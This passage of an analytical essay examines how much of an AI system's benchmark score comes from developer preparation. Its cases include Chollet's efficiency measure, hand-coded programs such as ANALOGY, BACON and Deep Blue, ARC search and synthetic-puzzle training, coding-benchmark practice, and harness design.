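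That limit can be very low. Before any adaptation, the study's three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math word problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Pretraining had evidently supplied most of what the model needed to reach that score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also define the information a model has about a task as the complexity of the task without the model minus its complexity with the model. This is the numerator of Chollet's P. They don't measure it, because they would need the shortest program that solves word problems without any model, and nobody knows how to find that.

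After pretraining alone, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits of adaptation to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little further. The developers' preparation may explain some of this difference, since they had included GSM8K's own training data in the post-training. But post-training on other material may also have made the model's existing knowledge easier to use, and the GSM8K result alone can't separate the two effects.

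### The internet as a prior

With a pretrained model, it is also unclear what P measures. Everything relevant in the engineer's program is there because the engineer prepared for the test. A language model has already been trained on much of the internet, including many explanations of number series that nobody collected for a particular test. P includes both this material and any practice the developer added deliberately, so a high P may reflect very little work on the task itself.

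*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) shows how much skill can come from training on other things. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without a check. The models were then tested on the first check in games they had not seen, and their highest-ranked legal reply matched the move played in 65–68% of games. For models with ordinary training, the figure was 68–71%.

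The models still lacked part of the skill. In a related experiment, the researchers left replies to check in the games but did not train the model to predict them. The model continued to give about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check. When the researchers restored the missing training, such models reached the target level with at most 0.78% of the data that a new model needed, or up to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted the training procedure.

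Marosi and Antal tested whether these models were simply quick to learn anything. They scrambled the labels of the correct moves to produce an artificial rule that was just as hard for a new model to learn. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. So the models' general training had given them something specific to real chess, even though the researchers had deliberately withheld the relevant lessons.

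Chollet has a reasonable answer for his own purpose. He wants to know what the machine had to do for itself, and for that it doesn't matter why the information was there. Starting the measurement before pretraining wouldn't improve the machine's score either, because the internet would count as experience instead of priors and would still be in the denominator.

The answer doesn't help someone who wants to know what the developer contributed to a particular score. A better measure is the difference between H(Sol|IS) for a system without the task-specific preparation and H(Sol|IS) for the same system with it. The troublesome H(Sol) cancels out, and both versions of the system include what was learned from the internet. Marosi and Antal come close to this comparison in their experiments, but they could control the training, which outsiders usually can't.

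ARC Prize avoids computing P by limiting the knowledge its puzzles require. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles need no language or specialised facts, only "Core Knowledge" such as the idea of an object, which children typically acquire before the age of four. If everyone who takes the test has these priors, differences in prior knowledge should matter less. The *Notes* blog post expresses doubt that people think with anything like "priors", and calls some of the chosen ones odd for a grid of numbers, such as the idea that objects influence each other by touching. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a benchmark built so closely around one class of abstraction puzzle will measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Declaring the priors also doesn't stop a developer from building others into a system.

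### Is knowledge a handicap?

Chollet's measure can give a system a lower score for having more built-in knowledge. Suppose a developer builds into the learner 300 bits of the solution that its training would never have supplied. P rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and GD falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the ratio drops from 1 to 0.25, although the system reaches the same skill.

Chen (2026) similarly objects in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that if intelligence is learning efficiency, people become less intelligent as they grow up, because children learn faster than adults. Chen adds that AI systems would be far more intelligent than humans, because they can take in hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time. This second point misreads Chollet, whose formula counts the amount of data, not the time spent on it, so needing hundreds of thousands of examples raises E and lowers the system's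 score. The point about children is harder to dismiss, because most people consider knowledge and judgment part of intelligence.

Chen also imagines one student who learns quickly at first and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but learns faster toward the end. It isn't obvious which learns more efficiently. Chollet's formula gives an answer once you fix the skill level θ, but the answer may change with the level you choose.

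Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition. Valiant replied that anyone proposing such a model needs to specify which real-world phenomenon it captures, and he doubted that any model could match the broad everyday notion of intelligence. For benchmarks, it is enough to capture how well a system copes when nobody has supplied the solution. On that reading, a low ratio is not a criticism of a knowledgeable system. Gurevich thinks that Chollet's mathematics can serve as motivation, but that Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on it.

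Some recent studies still measure efficiency but change the denominator to something they can count. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) uses cost, and finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) had eight students and several language models play 20 rounds of Twenty Questions and compared their cumulative rewards. All eight students scored higher than the best model, an old version of Claude.

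Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, tested newer models on chess, Go and Hex. The models' weights stayed fixed, but after each round of games a model could revise its notes, strategies and small programs for use in later rounds. The researchers measured how much each model's score on separate games rose per $1,000 spent on learning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play but gained 57 points per $1,000, compared with 298 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the harder of two chess settings, Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, while Sol rose from near zero to 36.9%.

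Subtracting the starting score prevents a model from getting credit for already being good at chess, but it doesn't remove the effect of prior knowledge. A model that has read a lot about chess may write better notes after a defeat, and a measure in dollars doesn't capture that advantage. Sol's efficiency also didn't carry over to NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, where its average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds of revisions.

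## Solutions written in by hand

When a program is written by hand, one can often read the code, or the developer's own account of it, and list what the developer had already worked out. Nobody can compute how many bits of a solution a developer supplied. The number-series program is an extreme case because it only applies the engineer's two rules. Most real programs also search, trying many combinations of ready-made steps, called primitives, and keeping whichever fits. The credit is then shared between the primitives a person chose and the search the machine ran.

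### A program for geometric analogies

Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, describes ANALOGY, a program he wrote for a type of puzzle found in intelligence tests. Each puzzle asks "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" In one example, A is a triangle with a small rectangle inside it and a dot above. In B the dot has gone, and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. C is a Z inside a larger shape, again with a dot above. Everyone Evans consulted chose the answer with no dot and the Z to the left of the larger shape. The program chose it too, as follows:

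1. Evans typed in each figure by hand as a list of coordinates for its lines and curves.
2. The program split each figure into separate objects.
3. It worked out which objects were inside, above or to the left of others, and which ones it could turn into each other by rotating, resizing or reflecting them.
4. It wrote a rule for getting from A to B: remove the dot, and move the inner object from inside the outer one to its left.
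5. It rejected two answers because they had the wrong number of objects. For each of the other three, it removed details from the rule until the rule also turned C into that answer. This left six candidate rules.
6. It chose the rule that kept most of the original detail.

Chollet slightly overstates the case when he uses ANALOGY as an example of developers who solve the abstract form of a test themselves and hard-code the solution, so that they, and not the AI, are solving the problems. The program put together the rule about the dot and the inner object from the figures, and Evans didn't write it in. In another puzzle, he replaced a large circle in the correct answer with a large square and ran the program again. It chose the same answer using a different rule. The first time it had removed the inner object, and now it removed the outer one and enlarged the inner one.

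But Evans had already worked out what a rule should look like, which relations between objects were worth noticing, and how to choose between rival rules. To choose, he used a "rather crude" measure of a rule's strength, which he found matched human opinion rather well. Someone new to such puzzles has to work all this out. Because Evans had done so, the program had only six rules to compare in his example.

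He also kept adding to the program. An earlier memo, *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1962), mentions that he was modifying it in several ways and running it on more test cases. At first the program could only separate objects that didn't touch. Evans later gave it a way to split overlapping ones, which at least one of his puzzles required. The basic method failed on another puzzle, in which the change from A to B was vertical and the matching change from C was horizontal. The program solved it only with an extension that swapped "left of" for "above" and tried again.

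Evans estimated that ANALOGY would solve 15 to 20 of the 30 questions on tests where the median score was 17 for ninth graders and 20 for twelfth graders. He hadn't run it on a complete test with known student scores, and most of the problems he had tried came from those same tests. He also thought it could reach about 25 with changes such as more relations and a better way of splitting figures, so the extra points would have come from his own further work on the puzzles.

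The half of the program that found the rules was more general than this suggests. It did not use the meanings of "inside" or "above", and its only input about the figures was the descriptions that the other half had punched onto cards, typically 15 to 20 cards per puzzle. In principle, it could have found rules for things other than drawings if somebody had described them in a suitable form.

### Who describes the problem?

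Describing a problem in a suitable form can be most of the work. BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws, shows how. It took a table of numbers and looked for a combination that stayed constant. Roughly speaking, if two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them. Here is the method applied to modern figures for three planets, with distance from the Sun and orbital period measured relative to the Earth's:

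| | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is almost constant. These three steps give Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

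Kepler spent years working out which quantities to compare, and at one point tried to explain the planets' distances by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that BACON is flawed as a model of discovery because it leaves out this search for the relevant data. In a passage quoted in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, they call BACON's developers "inadvertently guilty" of hindsight, since the program received only data that people had already selected and arranged.

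They made the same complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies between two situations. Its input is a list of statements about each situation. The engine pairs statements that use the same relation, discards pairings that conflict, and ranks a match higher if it preserves a whole connected system of relations. If a statement about the better-known situation has no counterpart in the other, the engine generates one. For example, given a description of water flowing between two vessels because their pressures differ, it can generate the hypothesis that heat flows between two objects because their temperatures differ.

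Desai (1997), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, shows how much the structure-mapping engine depends on the description it is given. To match hot coffee and an ice cube with flowing water, heat must be described as an object that moves from one to the other. For "coffee is like a drug", heat should instead be an attribute of the coffee, which the engine can mostly ignore. The person writing the description therefore has to know which analogy is coming. Moson's *Chapter 4 Salient Sentences* quotes Chalmers and colleagues as saying that researchers usually use what they know about a problem to put its data into a near-optimal form before the machine starts.

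One defence is that the engine was meant to explain how people understand an analogy they are given, not how they discover one. Desai replies that understanding is hard for the same reason. To make sense of "life is a journey", you have to decide which features of life matter, and the description that works for that analogy probably won't work for "life is like a box of chocolates".

The engine's developers answered the criticism in more detail in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998). They say that the engine's input usually contains irrelevant and misleading statements, so it has to pick the best match from many. They also point out that in a system called PHINEAS, other programs, rather than people, produced many of the descriptions. PHINEAS received an account of a hot brick cooling in cold water and had no theory of heat to explain it.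 It found a stored case in which a flow of liquid evened out two pressures, and used the engine to match pressure with temperature. It then proposed a new process, similar to the flow of liquid, and ran a simulation to check whether this would explain the cooling.

PHINEAS is a good answer to the charge that a person tailored each description to its analogy, but a weaker one to the charge that people had done the hard part. Researchers still wrote the language of physics that PHINEAS used to describe both the brick and the liquid, and the engine generally can't match two relations unless they have the same name. PHINEAS also searched its memory with an index designed for physics, which Forbus and colleagues call the least psychologically plausible part of the system.

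Forbus and colleagues also made the same complaint about Copycat, a program that their critics in Hofstadter's group favoured. Copycat works on puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does rst become?" It builds its own descriptions of the letter strings, but its designers decided in advance which concepts could stand in for each other (such as "successor" and "predecessor") and set by hand how easily each substitution could happen. Forbus and colleagues call this "hand-tailoring of inputs to achieve particular results".

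Both sides seem to be right about the other's program. A description written for one problem can reveal its answer, while a vocabulary written for a whole field reveals what kind of answer to look for. Testing on new problems, described by someone who doesn't know the intended analogy, would detect a tailored description, but not the help from the vocabulary if the problems came from the same field.

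Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar complaint about AI in general in a 1991 paper. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical review with the same main title, quotes his remark that researchers did the abstraction themselves, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search". One of his examples was a hungry person in a room with a chair and some bananas hanging out of reach. Researchers removed nearly everything that didn't matter by giving planning programs symbols for the person, chair and bananas instead of a photograph of the scene.

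### Deep Blue

The phrase "little to do but search" is a poor description of programs that do an enormous amount of searching. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, could examine up to about 200 million positions a second.

A program can't play chess by search alone. In tic-tac-toe, a program can follow every possible game to its end, and Chollet says such a program doesn't generalise at all, because nothing about the game is uncertain. A chess program has to stop long before the end and estimate who is winning with an evaluation function, which is a formula that scores each position.

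Deep Blue's formula used roughly 8,000 features of a position, such as how exposed the king was or whether a rook stood on an open file. Its developers set most of the values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. If they valued a certain rook placement at a third of a pawn, the machine would tend to choose moves that led to it, whether or not their judgement was right in that position. Grandmasters also compiled its main opening book of about 4,000 positions. For endings with five or fewer pieces, the machine could look up results that other programs had worked out.

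It is hard to say how much of the win came from the evaluation and how much from the search. An earlier version lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996, but the team then expanded both the hardware and the set of features, so comparing the two matches doesn't separate their effects. The search clearly added something the developers lacked, since none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They had worked out how a machine could find good moves in chess, but not which move to play in a given position against him.

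Go offers a rough test of how well search works without the expert knowledge. The same search method works for any game in which two players take turns and can see the whole board, including Go. But nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go, and programs that relied on hand-written ones remained at amateur level for years after Deep Blue's win. This suggests that the evaluation function contributed a great deal in chess, although Go is also harder to search, with around 250 possible moves in a typical position compared with about 35 in chess.

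Deep Blue's engineers could reuse what they had learned about running a search on many processors at once, but the program's values for rooks and kings were no use even in checkers, which is played on the same board. Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would not be exclusively a chess player, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

### Searching over hand-made steps

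The ARC puzzles seem to guard well against solutions written in by hand. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the contest organisers keep the test puzzles hidden, so an entrant can't simply write the rules into a program.

Johan Sokrates Wind nevertheless won the first contest, held on Kaggle in 2020, by solving about 20% of the hidden puzzles. He wrote 142 operations on grids by hand, and his program tried them in combination until it found a sequence that turned the "before" grids into the "after" grids.

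There are 142 sequences of one operation, 20,164 of two, about 2.9 million of three and about 407 million of four. A computer can get through the shorter ones quickly, and according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, most puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version, need only one or two steps. But what counts as one step depends on who writes the operations. One programmer might make "cut out the largest object" a single operation, while another has to build it from four simpler ones. If every operation differed in this way, a two-step solution for the first programmer would take eight steps for the second, and 142 operations give about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of that length. Real programs reduce the number by discarding sequences that give the same grids. A programmer who chooses the operations well has therefore done part of the search in advance.

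Together, the 2020 entries solved about half of the hidden puzzles, far more than Wind's did alone. Most of the successful programs used some form of brute-force search, so they probably differed partly in the operations that each programmer had thought to include.

Wind should still be judged differently from the engineer with the number-series program. He had never seen the hidden puzzles, and his program itself found the sequences of operations that solved them. By Chollet's verbal definition, that is developer-aware generalisation. But the 800 public puzzles had shown Wind what sort of operation would be useful, so he had anticipated many of the operations, though not how a particular puzzle would combine them.

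ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* lists making the puzzles "less brute-forcible" among the goals for the new version. Many of the new puzzles need several steps, each depending on the result of the last, which makes a search over ready-made operations take much longer.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 program with no neural network. AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses an ARC puzzle's examples, meaning a short one that makes few errors. "Reflect the grid" is much shorter than a list of every coloured square, so if it reproduces the examples, it is a good candidate. The evolutionary search repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps the more promising ones. Pattern-matchers based on simple ideas, such as the movement and counting that ARC's design assumes everyone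 understands, guide the search towards likely programs.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each, at a cost of $0.000035. The winner of the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize in December 2026 scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*. Case and Danger instead compare AlexNot with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, which ARC Prize lists at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%. AlexNot would have come third, but the comparison is generous because the 2025 scores were on hidden puzzles, while anyone can read the public ones before deciding which patterns a program should look for.

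The hidden puzzles provide better evidence. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. If NVARC's score of 24.0% is a fair baseline, AlexNot added about seven and a half percentage points on puzzles its developers hadn't seen. But the two scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so the real gain could be smaller or larger.

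The short running time suggests that AlexNot's guidance matters a lot, because 30 seconds doesn't allow much blind search. Yet its method isn't tied to coloured grids the way Deep Blue's evaluation was tied to chess. A second version, AlexNot-ODE, recovers known differential equations from small amounts of noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business. The complaint about BACON may apply here too, because whoever gives a program the right measurements has already done part of the scientist's work.

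An ARC developer may fairly build in counting and movement, but an operation such as "draw a line from the odd-coloured square to the nearest edge" is harder to classify. It uses only basic ideas, yet somebody may have written it to solve a public puzzle. Developers could find out how much such operations contribute by running the same search twice on hidden puzzles, once with operations written before anyone on the team had looked at an ARC puzzle and once with those written afterwards.

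## Training a system for the test

A developer who trains a system on examples doesn't need to write any operations, so there are none for anyone to read afterwards. If the system learns a rule, it has found the rule itself. For some systems, this partly answers Chollet's complaint about engineers who find the solution first. But his table of stored questions and answers also learns from examples, in a minimal sense, and simple arithmetic shows how well it can do that way.

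Suppose the number-series test contains only arithmetic progressions that start between 0 and 99 and rise by between 1 and 100 at each step. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 of these. A developer fills the table by drawing progressions at random, with repeats. After N draws, the table should hold about 1 − e^(−N/10,000) of the possible questions. That is 63% after 10,000 draws, 95% after 30,000 and over 99% after 50,000.

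The table will then score over 99%, but it can't continue 500, 503, 506, 509 correctly, because the largest answer it holds is 499 and the right one is 512. Chollet thinks dense enough sampling would work for any other task too, but the developer has to know where to sample. Fifty thousand draws were enough here only because the developer knew the test would consist of progressions in that range.

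A neural network would probably need far fewer examples than the table, because it can learn the constant difference and apply it to series it wasn't trained on. A network that does this has achieved something the table hasn't, although both may score 100%. Testing both on series with larger numbers would show the difference.

### Puzzles designed to defeat practice

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to make such a table useless. A puzzle typically has about three example pairs of grids. Each grid is up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at the output grid and must get every cell right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the stored answer to one doesn't help with another, and three examples are far too few for ordinary statistical learning.

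For ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in March 2025, ARC Prize published 1,000 puzzles for training and 120 for evaluation. It withheld two more sets of 120. Scores on the "semi-private" set determine the leaderboard during a contest, and companies may have seen some of this set when ARC Prize tested their models over the internet. Scores on the private set determine the final ranking. Each puzzle in the three evaluation sets was solved by at least two people.

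Training on examples helped contestants little at first, and hand-written searches like Wind's dominated for several years. During the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The breakthrough was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights after it receives a puzzle. If the puzzle has three example pairs, the system can practise predicting the third from the other two, then do the same with altered copies of the puzzle, before it attempts the real question.

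Under Chollet's framework, the system gets credit for learning a puzzle's rule, because it does so after the developer has finished. But most such systems have already practised on many other puzzles, so their scores reflect both kinds of training.

A few systems do without most of the earlier practice. CompressARC, whose paper won a prize in 2025, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that it scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that also started from random weights but trained on all the public puzzles together, without the answers to the evaluation questions. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

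Vakde likes ARC partly because every concept needed for the public evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles, which makes it a good test of learning from little data. This also makes ARC easier to prepare for. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle but are recognisably similar in kind, so a developer who can produce many more like them can train a system on a dense sample of rules instead of answers.

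### Making lookalike puzzles

ARC Prize describes how to do this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the next version of the benchmark:

1. A model generates new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and starts again.

Checking is easy because a grid is either right or wrong. The loop can produce millions of puzzles with little human work, and ARC Prize thinks enough of them could leave a model with little or nothing to adapt to on the real test.

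Contestants have openly used parts of this method. One project provided a generator for each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle, which could produce endless new puzzles with the same rule. Another used a language model to write generators for new rules. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, went further and won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about $0.20 per puzzle.

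The NVARC team broke puzzles down into concepts and used a series of language models to build new puzzles from them in stages. It trained a model of at most 4 billion parameters on 3.26 million samples, including altered copies of the same puzzle, and added test-time training. NVIDIA explains that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns" instead of fully searching for a program. While preparing the data, the team had already done much of the work that Wind's program did during the test.

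NVARC solved only about a quarter of the hidden puzzles, so the lookalikes evidently didn't cover them very thoroughly. It also had to infer each hidden puzzle's rule from a few examples. But the team's preparation probably mattered a good deal, because systems that trained on no such data had single-digit scores. That comparison is rough, since the systems also differed in size and design, and their makers tested them on different sets of puzzles.

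*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) provides a better comparison. It reports work for the 2026 contest in which the team kept the NVARC model and changed its training data. The team built a collection of 12,000 rules, using a program to reject any rule that behaved too much like one it had already accepted. Of 89,600 candidates, all written differently, about 35,000 did the same thing as another, sometimes after a rotation or reflection. A count of training puzzles can therefore greatly overstate their variety.

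From these rules they generated 95,993 puzzles. Their scores on the semi-private set were:

| Version of the NVARC model | Score |
|---|---|
| As released | 28.96% |
| After further training on 1,920 real ARC task records | 31.72% |
| The same, with better use of the computer | 33.06% |
| After further training on the real tasks and all 95,993 synthetic ones | 28.61% |

Scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the last figure doesn't prove that the synthetic puzzles did harm. But no version trained on them scored higher than the version trained on real puzzles alone.

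This is good evidence that more data doesn't always raise a score. It doesn't show that synthetic puzzles are useless, since the released model had already trained on millions of NVARC's samples before Nguyen and Trinh began. Their puzzles were also a poor imitation of the test. The output grid has the same shape as the input in 69.8% of pairs in ARC's public evaluation set, compared with 10.2% in theirs, and their typical input grid was about twice as large. The 1,920 real records seem to have been more useful because they carried information about the test.

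### Gemini 3 and the colour code

The leading AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of preparation. ARC Prize found one when it tested Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025. The prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's display assigns to those digits.

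*ARC Prize 2025* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data is well represented in the model, and that a new kind of overfitting affects ARC-AGI-1 and 2. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises training items and fails on new ones. Here the model can solve new items, but only because the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones and it has trained on so much similar material. ARC Prize couldn't determine whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it had raised the scores.

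The colour code supports the first part of this claim better than the second. ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with much discussion of them, and a model could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages, so the slip doesn't show that Google generated lookalike puzzles. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help much, since the puzzle is the same whatever the colours are called. The slip does show that the model could recognise an ARC puzzle from its format alone, and a model that can do that may also have practised strategies for solving such puzzles.

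Someone could test for part of this effect by presenting the hidden puzzles with unfamiliar symbols instead of digits and in an unfamiliar layout. A lower score would suggest that some of the model's success came from familiarity with the format. This test would not show how much came from familiarity with the kinds of rules the puzzles use.

ARC Prize concluded that hidden tests should differ in kind from anything the public has seen. When it introduced the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading systems scored below 1%. The drop can't be attributed to the loss of preparation alone, because the games also require players to explore and work out the goal.

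Scores on the older puzzles kept rising. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2, added in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, with the latest models from Google and Anthropic close behind. Either better reasoning or dense practice on ARC-like puzzles would produce such scores. Both have probably contributed, but the table gives no way to tell how much each did.

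### The 2026 contest

The Kaggle contest gives more control over what happens during the test. Entries run on four graphics processors without internet access. They have at most twelve hours for 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won in December 2026 with 91.25% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. The conditions rule out online lookups and help from a larger model as explanations for the winning score, and make it unlikely that the private puzzles had leaked into the system's training data.

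They don't rule out extensive practice on similar puzzles. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes describes what Yi-Chia Chen built into the system or what it worked out for itself once it had a puzzle. Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which would count in the system's favour. But NVARC also adapted at test time, after practising on millions of samples. Until someone separates Chen's contribution from the system's, the 91.25% score is strong evidence of skill at ARC puzzles and much weaker evidence that the system can handle a kind of puzzle it wasn't prepared for.

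Nguyen and Trinh's other experiments suggest what such a separation would look like. They took Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model with downloadable weights, and trained it on 1,036 of its own solutions to ARC puzzles, all with the correct final answer. They also gave it a better procedure for the test. Time was budgeted so that every question got one long attempt before any got a second, and after each answer the model wrote a program and checked it against the examples.

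Together these changes raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%, and most of the gain came from the procedure. ARC Prize had measured the unmodified model at 42.4% with no time limit. So the two contestants mainly helped the model do within the time limit what it could already do without one, and their extra training taught it little. Their best entry scored 56.67% using a larger model from the same family.

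If the contestants didn't supply most of the skill, it came from the model's original developer, Alibaba. The score doesn't show whether Alibaba had trained the model on ARC-like puzzles, and even contestants who fully disclose their own work may not know.

Models trained from scratch avoid that problem. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, well above NVARC's score a year earlier. Such a model's score doesn't depend on internet data, but it may depend heavily on whoever chose the practice puzzles.

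Entrants must publish their solutions to be eligible for a prize, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page. Other researchers can therefore retrain a winning system without its synthetic puzzles, or with puzzles written by people who have never seen ARC, and measure how far the score falls.

### Practising for coding tests

Developers can generate programming tasks in bulk, and a computer can check the answers. These two features also made the loop work for ARC.

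SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. A system must change the project's code so that it passes tests. John Yang, one of the benchmark's creators, told *MIT Technology Review* in May 2025 that developers had begun to tailor their systems to it. He said some agents near the top of the rankings performed very poorly when he tried them on another programming language. In his view, their makers had designed them for SWE-bench rather than for software engineering.

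Testing an agent in another programming language removes some of the developer's preparation but leaves the job much the same, as a good test of this kind should. However, models are pretrained on far more code in some languages than in others, so a weaker result in Rust may partly reflect less pretraining on Rust. Yang was also describing agents of early 2025, in an interview, and gave no figures.

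Yang also helped make this sort of preparation easier. *SWE-smith*, a 2025 paper he led, describes a way to automatically add bugs to a working Python project so that its tests fail. Each bug becomes a practice task in the style of SWE-bench. The researchers made about 50,000 of these tasks from 128 projects and used them to train a model that solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. Repairing broken code is useful, and practice at it should make a model better at the real job, so this isn't cheating. But the training also makes the benchmark a worse guide to how the model would do at programming work that nobody had turned into practice tasks.

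A training environment is a set of tasks of this kind, along with the software needed to attempt them and a way to reward success. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that companies take inspiration from benchmarks when they choose these environments, because they want good scores when they release a model. He thought this could happen without anyone intending to mislead, and that it might explain why models did so well on tests while making elementary mistakes in use. One of his examples was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

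Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thought the models were like the first student, but even more so.

He had no measurements to support his explanation, but it fits what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. Older models nearly caught up with newer ones on two benchmarks once every model had the same practice. *ARC-AGI-3* generalises the idea, arguing that reasoning models do well wherever they have enough knowledge of a field and a reliable way to check answers. If so, what a model can do depends heavily on which fields its developer chooses to equip with tasks and checkers.

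### Evidence that reused tests still work

Some well-known studies seem to show that this worry is exaggerated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues examined two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on which researchers had been testing image classifiers for years. If a decade of trial and error had fitted the classifiers to those test photographs, the classifiers should do worse on new ones, and the newest should have gained the least real accuracy.

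Recht and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the classifiers stayed in almost the same order, and gains on the old photographs came with even larger gains on the new ones. Overfitting to the old test would have made the gains on the new photographs smaller. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. Roelofs and colleagues also found little sign of overfitting in their study of 120 Kaggle competitions.

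These results show that a published ranking of image classifiers can remain valid after years of test reuse, and that a developer who claims a better method for recognising photographs has usually found one. But the new photographs came from the same kind of source and had the same categories as the old ones, so this comparison, like the Kaggle one, could detect overfitting to particular items but not preparation for the task.

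NVARC's entry in the 2025 ARC contest shows that a team can train a system for a test without clear evidence of overfitting to the leaderboard. The entry scored 27.64% on the set behind the running leaderboard and 24.03% on the private set. With only 120 puzzles in each set, a score near 25% has a standard error of about four points, so the difference is no evidence that the team had overfitted to the leaderboard. But the team had trained its model on millions of samples made to resemble the test, which would have helped equally with both sets.

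## Solutions supplied by the harness

NVARC's developers put their preparation into a model's weights. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and work on the harness, the software around the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists some of the choices for a game on a grid. The harness can show the model an image, a table of symbols or a note of what has just changed. It can take one move at a time or a whole sequence, and it can let the model run code. A developer who makes these choices well has done part of the thinking. Other people can usually read this work, unlike the results of training, because a harness consists of ordinary code and instructions in English.

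The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, the interactive games that ARC Prize released in March 2026.

### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time. Depending on the game, a move is a press of one of up to five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

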